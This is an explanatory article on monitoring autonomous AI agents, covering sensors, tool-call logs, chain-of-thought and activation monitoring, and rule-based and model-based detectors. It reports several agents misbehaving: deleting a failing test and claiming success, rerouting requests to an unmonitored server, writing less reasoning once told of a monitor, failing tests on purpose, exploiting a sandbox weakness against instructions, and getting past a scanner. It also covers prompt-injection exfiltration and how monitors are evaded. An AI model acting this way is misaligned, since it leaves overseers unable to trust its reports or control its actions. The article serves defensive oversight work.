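# Monitoring autonomous AI agents, and why monitors should be independent of the layers they watch

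## What a monitoring plane is

A monitoring plane is the set of components in an AI agent deployment that record what the agent does, judge whether something has gone wrong, and report it to a person or program that can act. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a command shell or a web browser, reads the result and chooses again. When an agent makes a mistake, it may already have deleted a folder or sent a payment, whereas a chatbot would only have written a bad sentence. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% of agents' tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

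Computer security measures fall into three categories: prevention, detection and response. Prevention keeps a bad event from happening, detection identifies it, and response limits the damage. For agents, prevention relies on constraints, which are technical measures that make an action impossible, such as permissions, network blocks and sandboxes (sealed-off parts of a computer where programs can run without touching the rest). The monitoring plane detects bad events and triggers the response.

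### A repair job, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program whose tests have begun to fail. The agent can run commands on her machine through a shell, and it can reach a package repository, an online collection of ready-made code libraries. The harness is the software between the model and the machine. It passes the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and keeps its history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which would handle the repair roughly as follows.

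The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, and the developer's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run something. Here it returns a call to run the tests. The harness runs them, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The output points to an outdated library. The model returns a call to fetch a newer version from the repository, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt. The model then edits three lines of code and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model writes a closing message to the developer, which ends the loop. This job took a handful of tool calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in answer to one request.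 The trajectory is the full ordered record of a run, including its messages, reasoning, calls and results.

Constraints apply when the harness executes a tool call. The sandbox may let shell commands write only inside the project folder, a network block may allow traffic only to the package repository, and a permission setting may hold a command until the developer clicks "approve". These limits have to be enforced outside the model, because the model can misread or disregard the passage in the prompt that describes them. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. If the agent fetched its library through one of those other tools, the shell's sandbox would not restrict the download.

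If the agent deletes the failing test instead of updating the library, the remaining tests pass and the agent reports success in its closing message. Every constraint in the example permits the deletion, because it is a write inside the project folder. To catch it, a person or program has to compare what the agent did with what the developer wanted.

### Six parts in a chain

Monitoring of this kind takes six parts: a sensor, a record, a detector, an alert, a responder, and a means of stopping the agent.

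The sensor copies events into a record as they happen, for instance each tool call as it passes through the harness. The agent's own prompt can't serve as this record, because Codex replaces a conversation that grows too long with a shorter version, and a reviewer who relied on the prompt would miss whatever that version left out. The record is often a tree, with one entry for the run and, beneath it, an entry for each model call and each tool call. The OpenTelemetry project has proposed standard names for these entries but still labelled them experimental in mid-2026, according to *Agent observability* from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body.

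The detector reads the record and decides whether to raise an alert. In the repair job it could be a simple rule that fires when a test file disappears, or a second language model that reads the trajectory and judges whether the work matches the request. The alert and its evidence go to a responder, which may be an engineer on duty or an automatic procedure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, recommends that alerts include excerpts of the prompt, the proposed effects and a confidence level, so that responders can sort them quickly. The survey also lists ways to stop the agent while preserving the state of the session for investigators: pausing its tools, switching it to a dry run, revoking its short-lived credentials and restricting its network access. Several of these measures tighten constraints on the agent after it has acted. The monitoring plane doesn't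 have to control those constraints itself, but it needs a working way to trigger them.

If any one part fails, the agent carries on. Suppose each of the six parts works on 95 of every 100 bad events that reach it. The chain then stops the agent about 74 times in 100, since 0.95 to the sixth power is 0.735. Published figures tend to cover only one part, so they are a poor guide to how well the whole chain works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how AI companies review transcripts of agents that work inside the company. Monitor models flag suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers look at the flagged ones and decide what to do. Anthropic tests this arrangement with made-up transcripts of harmful behaviour and reports how often the monitors flag them. It does not report how often those transcripts reach a human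 reviewer, and later filters can discard a flagged transcript. GovAI asks companies to publish the share that reaches review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

The delay matters because a chain can finish too late even if every step works. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

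A broken chain and a working chain that watches a well-behaved agent are both quiet. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) includes a way to tell them apart in its design for detecting intrusions in agent systems, a concept that has not yet been tested empirically. Suppose a rule requires human approval before some action, and the record holds no approval. The system marks the approval "unobserved" only if it can establish that the approval sensors were working at the time. Otherwise it marks the approval "unknown". Even "unobserved" does not prove that nobody approved, since the approval could have happened outside the system.

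### Where the word "plane" comes from

Brömme uses the phrase "monitoring plane" without formally defining it, and no agreed standard definition exists. The term "plane" comes from network engineering. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis et al., 2015), a reference document from the Internet Research Task Force, divides the work of a network into planes. The forwarding plane, also called the data plane, forwards, drops or alters packets. The control plane decides how devices should treat packets and sends those decisions to the devices. The management plane monitors the devices as well as configuring and maintaining them, and there is no separate monitoring plane.

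Writers on agents divide systems into planes differently, and they don't all use the same division. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools), has a policy plane, an execution plane and a "detection and analytics" plane. Microsoft sells a "control plane" for agents that combines observation with guardrails and policy controls. According to the network engineers' document, planes can sit on separate machines or share a single device, so calling something a plane identifies its job but doesn't tell us whether it would keep working if something next to it failed.

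"Monitoring" is not much better defined. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call the field's common terminology "nascent". In the report, they use "monitoring" to mean any type of measurement of a system in use, which would include a yearly user survey about the system. For agents, the relevant sense is closer to what Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines as real-time failure detection, in which automated systems track an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or escalate to a human.

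### Evaluation, audit, observability, approval

Four other practices produce evidence about agents or checks on them, and people easily take each for monitoring.

A pre-deployment evaluation measures how an agent tends to behave. The agent's developers could give it a thousand broken programs before release and count how often it deletes a test. Our developer could not tell from this rate whether the agent deleted a test on her machine this afternoon, and a rate measured in a controlled setting may not apply to her machine. Rao and colleagues point out that a model can behave differently when given the same input again, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

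An audit uses the same records as monitoring, but later and for a different purpose. Brömme distinguishes runtime detection, which looks for deviations in a running process, from incident analysis, which reconstructs how something happened, and from audit, which checks retained evidence against a policy. The transcript review that GovAI describes is close to an audit, because reviewers see an action only after the agent has taken it. It still counts as monitoring because people are assigned to read and respond on an ongoing basis while the deployment continues. They may be able to stop an agent from deleting a second test, although they see the first deletion too late to prevent it.

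Performance observability means tracking uptime, response times and the health of the services a system depends on. It often uses the same sensors as monitoring, and a company that has it may think its agents are already adequately monitored. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants poisoned text among the documents an agent consults. The agent stays available and answers users correctly while it executes hidden commands in the background, so the usual performance metrics don't reveal the attack.

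Human approval of single actions is a constraint, because each action can't proceed until a person approves it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people get many such requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. But even an attentive approver sees only one action at a time. Developers often delete obsolete tests, so this deletion looks bad only alongside the original request and the cheerful closing message.

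### Two hard cases

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue has features of both a constraint and a monitor. A classifier reviews each tool call before it runs, looking for risks such as mass deletion of files, leaks of sensitive data and malicious code (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It allows calls it rates as safe and blocks those it rates as risky, in which case the model has to find another approach. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that this check would become the default on several subscription plans, and claimed, based on Anthropic's own testing, that it catches more dangerous commands than manual review does.

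When the classifier blocks a call, it acts as a constraint, however much judgement the decision takes. It is also part of a monitoring plane, as a detector, if the harness stores the verdict and a responder learns of it. If only the agent learns of the refusal, it can try another route without anyone knowing about the blocked attempt. Such attempts are worth knowing about, and Brömme treats repeated or redirected attempts on the same restricted resource after a refusal as a separate type of deviation. When the classifier has both roles, a single misjudgement lets the call run and also prevents the alarm, which is a problem of monitor independence.

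A log that nobody reads is not monitoring, because it has a sensor and a record but nothing after them. It can still be worth keeping. *SoK* recommends append-only logs that reveal any tampering, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident. But logging everything may not be practical. Srikumar and Nguyen judge, for example, that if a bank used agents to sign up new clients, storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical.

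Monitoring can also fail at the alert stage, where the failure is harder to see. When alerts arrive faster than staff can review them, some go unread, just as logs can. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout.

### Constrain or watch

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that sandboxes and limits on what agents can do matter, but that relying on them alone assumes one can predict the failures. They are answering the objection that monitoring is the wrong approach because such constraints would leave less to watch for. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a threat analysis of an agent that monitors computer networks, similarly argues that nobody can realistically expect to eliminate every route of attack in advance, because agents adapt and behave unpredictably.

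A constraint can list what it allows and forbid everything else, as the network block in the repair job does. Its author then doesn't have to foresee the harm that each forbidden action might do, but still has to foresee which of the allowed actions could do harm. The agent must be able to write in the project folder, which also contains the tests. A rule against changing the tests would also stop the agent from legitimately correcting a test that was wrong. More exact rules also take work, and Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability must be configured.

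A detector can use a looser standard than a control that blocks actions, such as whether the changes serve the developer's request, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a false block may make the whole task fail. Someone still has to choose that standard and can choose badly. An alert also can't reverse a payment that has already gone through. Partnership on AI therefore calls for controls before an action, during it and across steps, and considers them more necessary when nobody can undo the result.

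## The signals a monitor can read

Suppose the developer's network block is looser this time and lets the agent repairing her program reach the web. Halfway through the job, the agent uploads a settings file from the project folder to a public file-sharing site, though she never asked it to. The file contains the password to a customer database.

The agent may have meant to send an error log to a diagnostic service and picked the wrong file. It may have followed an instruction that a stranger planted on a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the upload may be one step in a larger plan. Such an upload is plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents safety tests of the company's flagship model, rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and gives uploads of sensitive data to unapproved services as an example of severity 3. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding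 tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses at severity 3 or above, though that range also covers behaviours other than uploads.

Evidence of the upload could come from the machine and its network, the harness, the model's written reasoning, the model's internal state, or people outside the deployment.

### Network, identity and operating-system events

A firewall logs the time, destination and amount of data for each connection. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file, start a program or use the network, and a sensor there can report each one. Identity systems log which account or credential signed in to which service.

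For the upload, kernel events would show that a process started by the harness opened the settings file and then connected to an outside address. The firewall log would confirm that data left. Nothing the agent writes about its own conduct changes these entries, so they are good evidence that an upload happened. But encryption usually hides the content from a network sensor, and the same events would appear if the developer had asked for the upload. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that system-level tools in general can't distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a hijacked agent writing malicious code.

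Identity logs are also limited because they record which credential was used, not who used it. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. A log of the access would presumably show the service rather than Astra. Giving each agent its own account helps only while the agent uses only that account.

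The agent shapes this signal by choosing the actions that produce the events. It could also alter stored records if it gained enough control of the machine.

### Tool-call records

The harness writes these records as it runs each call. The entry for the upload would contain the full command, including the file name and address, and would appear after the developer's request. A reviewer could see that she asked for a library fix and that nobody mentioned file sharing. If harnesses adopt the shared conventions that OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes, one detector could read records from several harnesses.

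The record shows what the agent asked the harness to do, which may not be everything that happened as a result. If the agent writes a script and asks the harness to run it, the entry may show only that a script ran successfully, and not the upload that the script performed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. A gateway, which checks traffic between the harness and its tool servers, reliably covers one to three of them, depending on the setup. Controls inside the harness cover the actions that pass through its dispatcher, but not, for example, the later actions of a program that keeps running after the call returns. Most of these findings come from analysing designs, as the test workload exercised only four of the 15 routes.

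Protecting privacy further limits what a monitor can read. AAIF warns that tool arguments, results and prompts can carry personal data, credentials or company secrets into the record, and advises operators to remove them as early as practical. This is sensible, because otherwise the log could contain a second copy of a database password. But the record may then show the detector that a file left, and not that the file held a password. Replacing the password with a label such as "database credential" would preserve that information without exposing the password itself.

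The agent also writes the command that the harness copies and does the work surrounding that command. OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage the company's reconstructed systems without alerting monitors. In one run, Astra rerouted a request to an unmonitored server while continuing legitimate benchmark work, and described the change as a narrow, isolated test. The monitor could read Astra's actions and reasoning but didn't rate the change as suspicious enough to flag.

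### Visibility against isolation

Designers of intrusion detection systems faced a similar choice before language models. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum distinguish two ways to defeat a detector. An intruder can evade it by disguising malicious activity, or attack it by tampering with the detector or something it relies on. A detector inside the watched machine has access to the machine's files, programs and memory, which makes evasion harder. But an intruder who takes over the machine can usually keep the detector from detecting anything or make it send false reports. A detector out on the network keeps working after the takeover, but it can only infer from traffic what is happening inside the machine.

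In their own design, they try to get both by running the watched machine as a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and putting the detector outside it. The virtual machine monitor, the layer of software underneath, can inspect all of the machine's memory and intercept some of its operations, while programs inside the machine can't reach the detector. If the detector crashes, this layer can suspend the machine until the detector restarts.

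A detector outside the operating system sees memory pages and processor registers, whereas one inside would see files and programs. It has to interpret this raw data using knowledge of how the operating system arranges it, so an intruder who changes the arrangement can mislead the detector. Moving the detector outside makes it much harder to attack but leaves some room for evasion.

The harness is the inside position for monitoring an agent. It holds the request, the conversation and the command in readable form, but it is also the software the agent works through. The kernel is further out. According to Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, a sensor there can observe every route except actions that stay within the harness's own memory, but its records lack message content and include processes unrelated to the agent.

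Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to recover the missing meaning through what they call boundary tracing. It collects two streams of data without changing the agent's code. The first contains the messages between the agent and its model, which AgentSight reads where the machine's encryption library handles them as plain text. The second contains kernel events, such as programs starting, files opening and connections going out.

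AgentSight links model responses to kernel events in three ways. It builds a family tree of processes, so that it can trace a child program's actions back to the agent. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response. It also matches file names, addresses and commands in the response against those in the kernel events. A second language model then reads the combined trace and judges whether the actions fit the task.

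One AgentSight test closely resembles our upload. A coding agent was told to download and build a program whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated goal. Tracing lengthened three ordinary coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average.

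This shows that the method can work, but one staged attack isn't enough to estimate how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries tamper-proof, which seems too strong, because AgentSight runs on the agent's own machine and relies on that machine's kernel. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had already warned that moving a detector into the kernel doesn't fully protect it, since an intruder with enough privileges can often modify the kernel too. An agent with ordinary user rights couldn't do that, but one that had gained administrator rights might.

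### Chain of thought

A reasoning model writes text for itself before it answers or acts, and this chain of thought may give the purpose of an action. Before the upload, the agent might write that the diagnostic service needs a log file, or that a web page requires the settings file as a build step. The kernel events would be the same in both cases. But the agent writes this evidence itself, and nothing forces it to include what actually drives the action.

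OpenAI relies on this signal. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says the company monitors all of Astra's tool-using work, both internally and for customers. The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

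According to the system card, OpenAI measured this by having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether it changed its answer because of a planted hint or cheated on a coding task. One version of the monitor receives only the chain of thought, another only the actions and outputs, and a third receives everything. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

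The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both when it read only the chain of thought and when it read the full record. It did better on Astra when it saw only actions. Some of that gain is a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them. Some of it isn't reassuring. In one test both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was caught more often because it hid them less skilfully. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better overall than monitors that could see only actions, so the chain of thought is still useful.

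Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and in several tests the gap largely closes when Astra writes at length. Astra may also need less written reasoning to solve problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra for the system card, measured the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The limit was 30.9-minute problems for Astra and 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

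Models' ability to control the text of their chains of thought is a separate problem. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

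OpenAI also tested whether Astra would use this control against a monitor, by instructing it to attack a honeypot, or decoy system. The monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When a message merely informed Astra that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful attacks came with no chain of thought. The monitor with the full record still caught every one, because the actions revealed them.

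Our upload is similar. The act is visible whatever the agent writes, so if the chain of thought revealed nothing, the developer would lose only the explanation. An uninformative chain of thought is a more serious loss when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately fail questions in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which had the full record, caught almost none from either model, even when nobody had told the models to hide the failures.

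As OpenAI stresses, these results mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor. The honeypot result is an important exception, because there Astra wrote less after only learning about the monitor, without being told to evade it. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

OpenAI adds that it has found no sign of Astra hiding the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. The evidence includes a test in which Astra had to solve a hard mathematics problem in secret while doing a programming task, and a monitor with the full record detected this every time. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, considers the claim that Astra can't hide its reasoning this way unjustified. The test itself gives at least one reason for doubt, because the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics. A monitor in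 real use wouldn't be told what kind of hidden reasoning to look for.

Not every new model has Astra's level of control over its chain of thought. On 22 September, OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol, another model of the same generation. It followed the rules about its chain of thought in 23.2% of cases at the same length, far below Astra but above GPT-5.6 Sol, and it showed no evasion in the honeypot test.

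The longer-term outlook is worse. *Astra is hard to monitor*, another LessWrong commentary, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop doing its present job within a year. OpenAI writes that similar declines in future models would soon leave it with much less confidence in its current monitors. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried about Astra's looped architecture, in which the model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly and can do more work without writing anything. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until no person could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

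### Activation probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses some of these numbers to estimate some aspect of the model's state. Only someone who runs the model can attach a probe. A company that rents a model over the internet normally receives only text, so it depends on the provider for this signal.

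Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested probes that read a model's activations just before an agent acts. They used two openly available models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and recorded tool-use tasks from NVIDIA. At each step, they averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action and passed the result through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler features a person can try to label. One probe then predicted whether the step called for a tool, and another predicted whether the upcoming call carried low, medium or high risk.

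The tool-need probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would have scored around 50%. The probe picks up calls that the agent should have made but didn't, which a log can't contain. In a replay with GPT-OSS, it flagged about 258 of 343 such omissions.

The risk probe has higher scores, 90.3% and 88.5%, but they are less informative because most of the tool calls were low-risk. In the GPT-OSS test, 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk, so a probe that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8%, and it would have scored 86.7% for Gemma. The results on dangerous calls are more useful. The probe caught 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, so it missed roughly three in ten on data of the same kind as its training data. It did worse on a second benchmark with different tools and risk categories.

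The upload would probably count as high-risk, because Tatsat and Shater put outbound communication in that category. So would an upload the developer had requested, because their labels grade how serious a call's consequences could be, regardless of whether anyone authorised it. Several of the features that mattered most for risk concern passwords and logins, which suggests that the probe partly responds to the subject of the conversation. A settings file full of credentials might trigger it even if the agent did nothing with the file.

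Simpler probes that read the raw activations were more accurate on the main test data, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the autoencoder because a reviewer can see which features led to a warning. To check this, they switched off the ten strongest features at ten steps with GPT-OSS, which reversed four of the probe's decisions. The test was small, and it examined what the probe depends on, which may differ from what causes the model to act.

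Activations should be harder to fake than a chain of thought, because an agent doesn't compose them the way it composes text. But Tatsat and Shater didn't test a model that was trying to mislead the probe, so their results can't settle whether activations are harder to fake. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating in case chains of thought become less informative.

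### Reports from outside parties

Someone outside the deployment may notice the upload first. The file-sharing site might report a password in a public file, or the customer whose data is in the database might report strange logins. These reports can arrive even when every sensor on the developer's machine has failed. They can also reveal consequences that her own records would never contain, such as a stranger using the password. But outsiders see only what reaches them, seldom know which agent was responsible, and may report the problem long after the file has spread.

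Outside evaluators produce a more systematic version of this signal, usually about a model's tendencies rather than one upload. They can also find faults in the monitoring. While testing Astra, the UK AI Security Institute found that the customer interface often failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber tasks. A customer's detector that relied on those summaries would have had large gaps in its input. Evaluators' access can also be limited. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them.

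An agent can influence outsiders through what it tells them. In a simulation by the UK institute, Astra used fake identities and legitimate contributions to win software developers' trust, then tried to slip in malicious code. Apollo found that Astra sometimes repeated false claims when asked follow-up questions about data it had falsified. The file-sharing site's own copy of the settings file is therefore better evidence than the agent's explanation of why the file is there.

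### The five signals compared

| Signal | Meaning for the upload | Reach | Delay | Dependence on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, identity and operating-system events | A process opened the file and sent data to an outside address, for unknown reasons | Nearly all actions on a machine with a kernel sensor; little of their content | Usually seconds or less | Low: the agent causes the events but doesn't write the entries |
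| Tool-call records | The command, alongside the developer's request | Calls that pass through the harness; sometimes not what a script then does | Available before or as the call runs | Medium: the harness writes the entry, but the agent composes the command |
| Chain of thought | Possibly the reason for the upload | Only what the model writes; customers may receive incomplete summaries | Available before the call if a monitor reads it live | High: the agent is the author |
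| Activation probes | The next call could have serious consequences, authorised or not | Only models whose internal state the operator can read | Available before the call | Probably lower than for text, but untested against a model trying to mislead the probe |
| Reports from outside parties | The exposed file or the harm that followed | Only what outsiders encounter | Often hours or longer; a report may never come | Low for what outsiders observe directly, high for what the agent tells them |

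## How a monitor decides that something is wrong

A detector must turn the evidence about the password upload into a verdict, which may be a plain yes or no, a number, or a severity level with a written reason. Detectors reach a verdict in four main ways. Fixed rules check one tool call at a time, and temporal rules check the order and timing of several calls. Anomaly scores measure how unusual a session is. Reviewer models read the trajectory and judge it.

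### Fixed rules on single calls

A fixed rule is a condition that a program can test on one call without remembering earlier ones. An engineer picks some fields of the call, such as the destination and the content, and lists the values to accept or refuse. When the agent makes a call, the detector compares those fields with the list and returns "permit" or "reject". Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, tests a rule of this kind on a system that repairs faults in other software and then sends a report to an outside address. The rule accepts a report only if the address is on an approved list and the text doesn't contain a marker that stands for a secret key.

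A similar rule would catch our upload, because nobody would have put a public file-sharing site on the list. It would produce the same result every time, and the developer could see exactly why it fired. It would also be fast. In Ferrando's timing tests, attaching one monitor to a tool call added about 0.3 milliseconds, but that monitor did no real work, so the figure covers only the connecting software.

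A fixed rule finds only what its author wrote down. Ferrando notes that the marker is a stand-in, not a general detector of secrets, so a password in another format would go undetected. A fixed rule can also flag legitimate work. For example, a rule against deleting tests would flag every developer who removes an obsolete one.

### Rules about order and time

Some actions are right or wrong depending on what came before them. "No destructive action without a current approval" is a sensible policy, but a program can't check it until someone specifies which actions are destructive, what counts as an approval and how long an approval stays current. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks running programs against precise specifications like this. Ferrando's specification covers destructive repairs and also requires a recent checkpoint, a saved state that the system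 can return to:

*repair requested → (approval completed within the last 6 steps) and (checkpoint completed within the last 3 steps)*

The arrow means "only if". Each tool request counts as one step, and so does each successful completion. Suppose an approval completes at step 2. The agent requests diagnostics at step 3 and gets them at step 4, then requests a checkpoint at step 5, which completes at step 6. At step 7 it requests the repair. The approval is five steps old and the checkpoint is one step old, so the monitor permits the repair. If the agent had run the diagnostics twice, the approval would be seven steps old, and the monitor would reject the repair until someone approved it again. Ferrando chose the limits of six and three for illustration, and a company would have to set its own.

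The rule depends on what confirms the approval. In Ferrando's design, a separate trusted function does this, and a claim of approval in the agent's own text does not count.

A monitor's verdict also depends on whether it tracks attempts or effects. If the monitor refuses an unapproved repair, the agent has still attempted it, so a rule of "no unapproved request, ever" would remain violated permanently. If every violation blocks the agent, the monitor would then refuse properly approved requests too. Ferrando's monitor instead checks whether the current request is allowed, given what has been completed. A second monitor can record the refused attempt.

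Ferrando tested the temporal rule and the fixed rule on seven scripted sequences containing 34 tool requests, of which six were unsafe. Without a monitor, all six went through. The temporal rule alone stopped four. It missed a report to an unapproved address and a report containing a secret. It missed the second because the application had wrongly labelled the text as harmless and the monitor received only the label. The fixed rule alone also stopped four, but it missed a repair with no approval and another with a stale approval. Together, the rules stopped all six unsafe requests and blocked none of the 28 safe ones.

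In these tests, the two kinds of rule caught different things because each monitor received information that the other lacked, and that reason should apply widely. The numbers don't measure how often such rules would catch a real agent, since Ferrando wrote both the requirements and the scripts. A small language model chose the actions in only four further runs, one for each scenario.

Ferrando also proves, more generally, that if two histories look identical to a monitor but call for different answers, the monitor can't get both right. In one test, someone approved work on incident A, and the system then tried to send a report about incident B. The monitor rejected the report when each event in its records was labeled with its incident. When Ferrando removed those labels, the same monitor let the report through, because the approval and the report now looked like they were for the same incident.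 Similarly, if an engineer removes diagnostic events to save storage, an old approval can look recent because fewer steps are recorded after it.

### Anomaly scores

Both kinds of rule require someone to specify in advance what is forbidden. An anomaly score relies on past data instead. The designer collects ordinary sessions, estimates how often each action follows another, and assigns higher scores to new actions that are less likely. Ferrando mentions a similar system, ProbGuard, which learns a probabilistic model of how agents run and intervenes when it predicts a safety risk.

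A common score for an action is the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose that after a failed test, agents in past repair sessions edited a source file half the time and sent data to an unfamiliar address one time in a thousand. In base 2, the edit scores 1 and the upload scores about 10. The detector takes the average or highest score in a session and raises an alert if it exceeds a threshold. The designer might set the threshold so that only one in a thousand past sessions exceeded it. The false-alarm rate would then be about 0.1%, as long as the past sessions were harmless and future ones resemble them.

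Anomaly detection is unreliable when ordinary behaviour changes or misbehaviour is common. Harmless sessions can start to score highly after a new model or a new kind of project is introduced, because they differ from past sessions. Misbehaviour that is already common in the data scores low, so if agents often delete inconvenient tests, the detector learns that deleting tests is normal. Unusual behaviour may also be legitimate, such as an upload that the developer asked for.

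This makes anomaly scores more useful for choosing what to look at next than for deciding whether to stop the agent. Unlike the risk probe described earlier, an anomaly score needs no labelled examples, so it can flag something nobody has seen before, but it doesn't show what that thing is.

### Reviewer models

A reviewer model is a language model that checks an agent's trajectory for misconduct. A program sends it the trajectory, or as much as it can take in at once, along with a severity scale and descriptions of the kinds of misconduct to look for. The reviewer returns a category, a severity and an explanation, and the program raises an alert if the severity is high enough.

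Some failures can be detected only by interpreting the user's request. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that was told not to send Slack messages and switched off security alerts because it thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications. A fixed rule could detect that the alerts were switched off, but someone or something has to interpret the instruction to decide whether the user had asked for that.

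An AI reviewer takes computing time and can itself be wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI to investigate the July 2026 breach of the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on model use. The investigators were still unsure whether their AI readers had told them the truth. A rule that misfires can be fixed by editing a line, but an AI reviewer's misreading may be harder to correct because it can depend on wording, instructions and chance.

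### When every step looks acceptable

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the best public account of why checking single actions is not enough. It describes an internal model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods, and that had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

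In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results to a public code repository. The model followed those instead, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could submit. Coding agents routinely submit code to repositories, and this submission was wrong only because of an instruction from much earlier in the run.

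In another case, while working on a problem, the model found that other systems had already submitted successful private solutions. It tried to recover them from the evaluation's own servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt, but the model got past it in several steps. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. It asks both whether an action is allowed and what outcome the sequence of actions is working toward.

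A temporal rule could have caught this if someone had thought to forbid further attempts on the same data after a block, but a persistent agent can find sequences that nobody anticipated. A reviewer with the whole trajectory had a much easier job here, because the model wrote openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get round the scanner. A model like Astra often writes less about what it is doing, so a reviewer would have less evidence.

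OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops, checking for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the evidence and either stops the work or lets it continue. This improves on a scanner that can only refuse one call, because a pause interrupts the plan and brings in a person. OpenAI also built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect an agent's actions.

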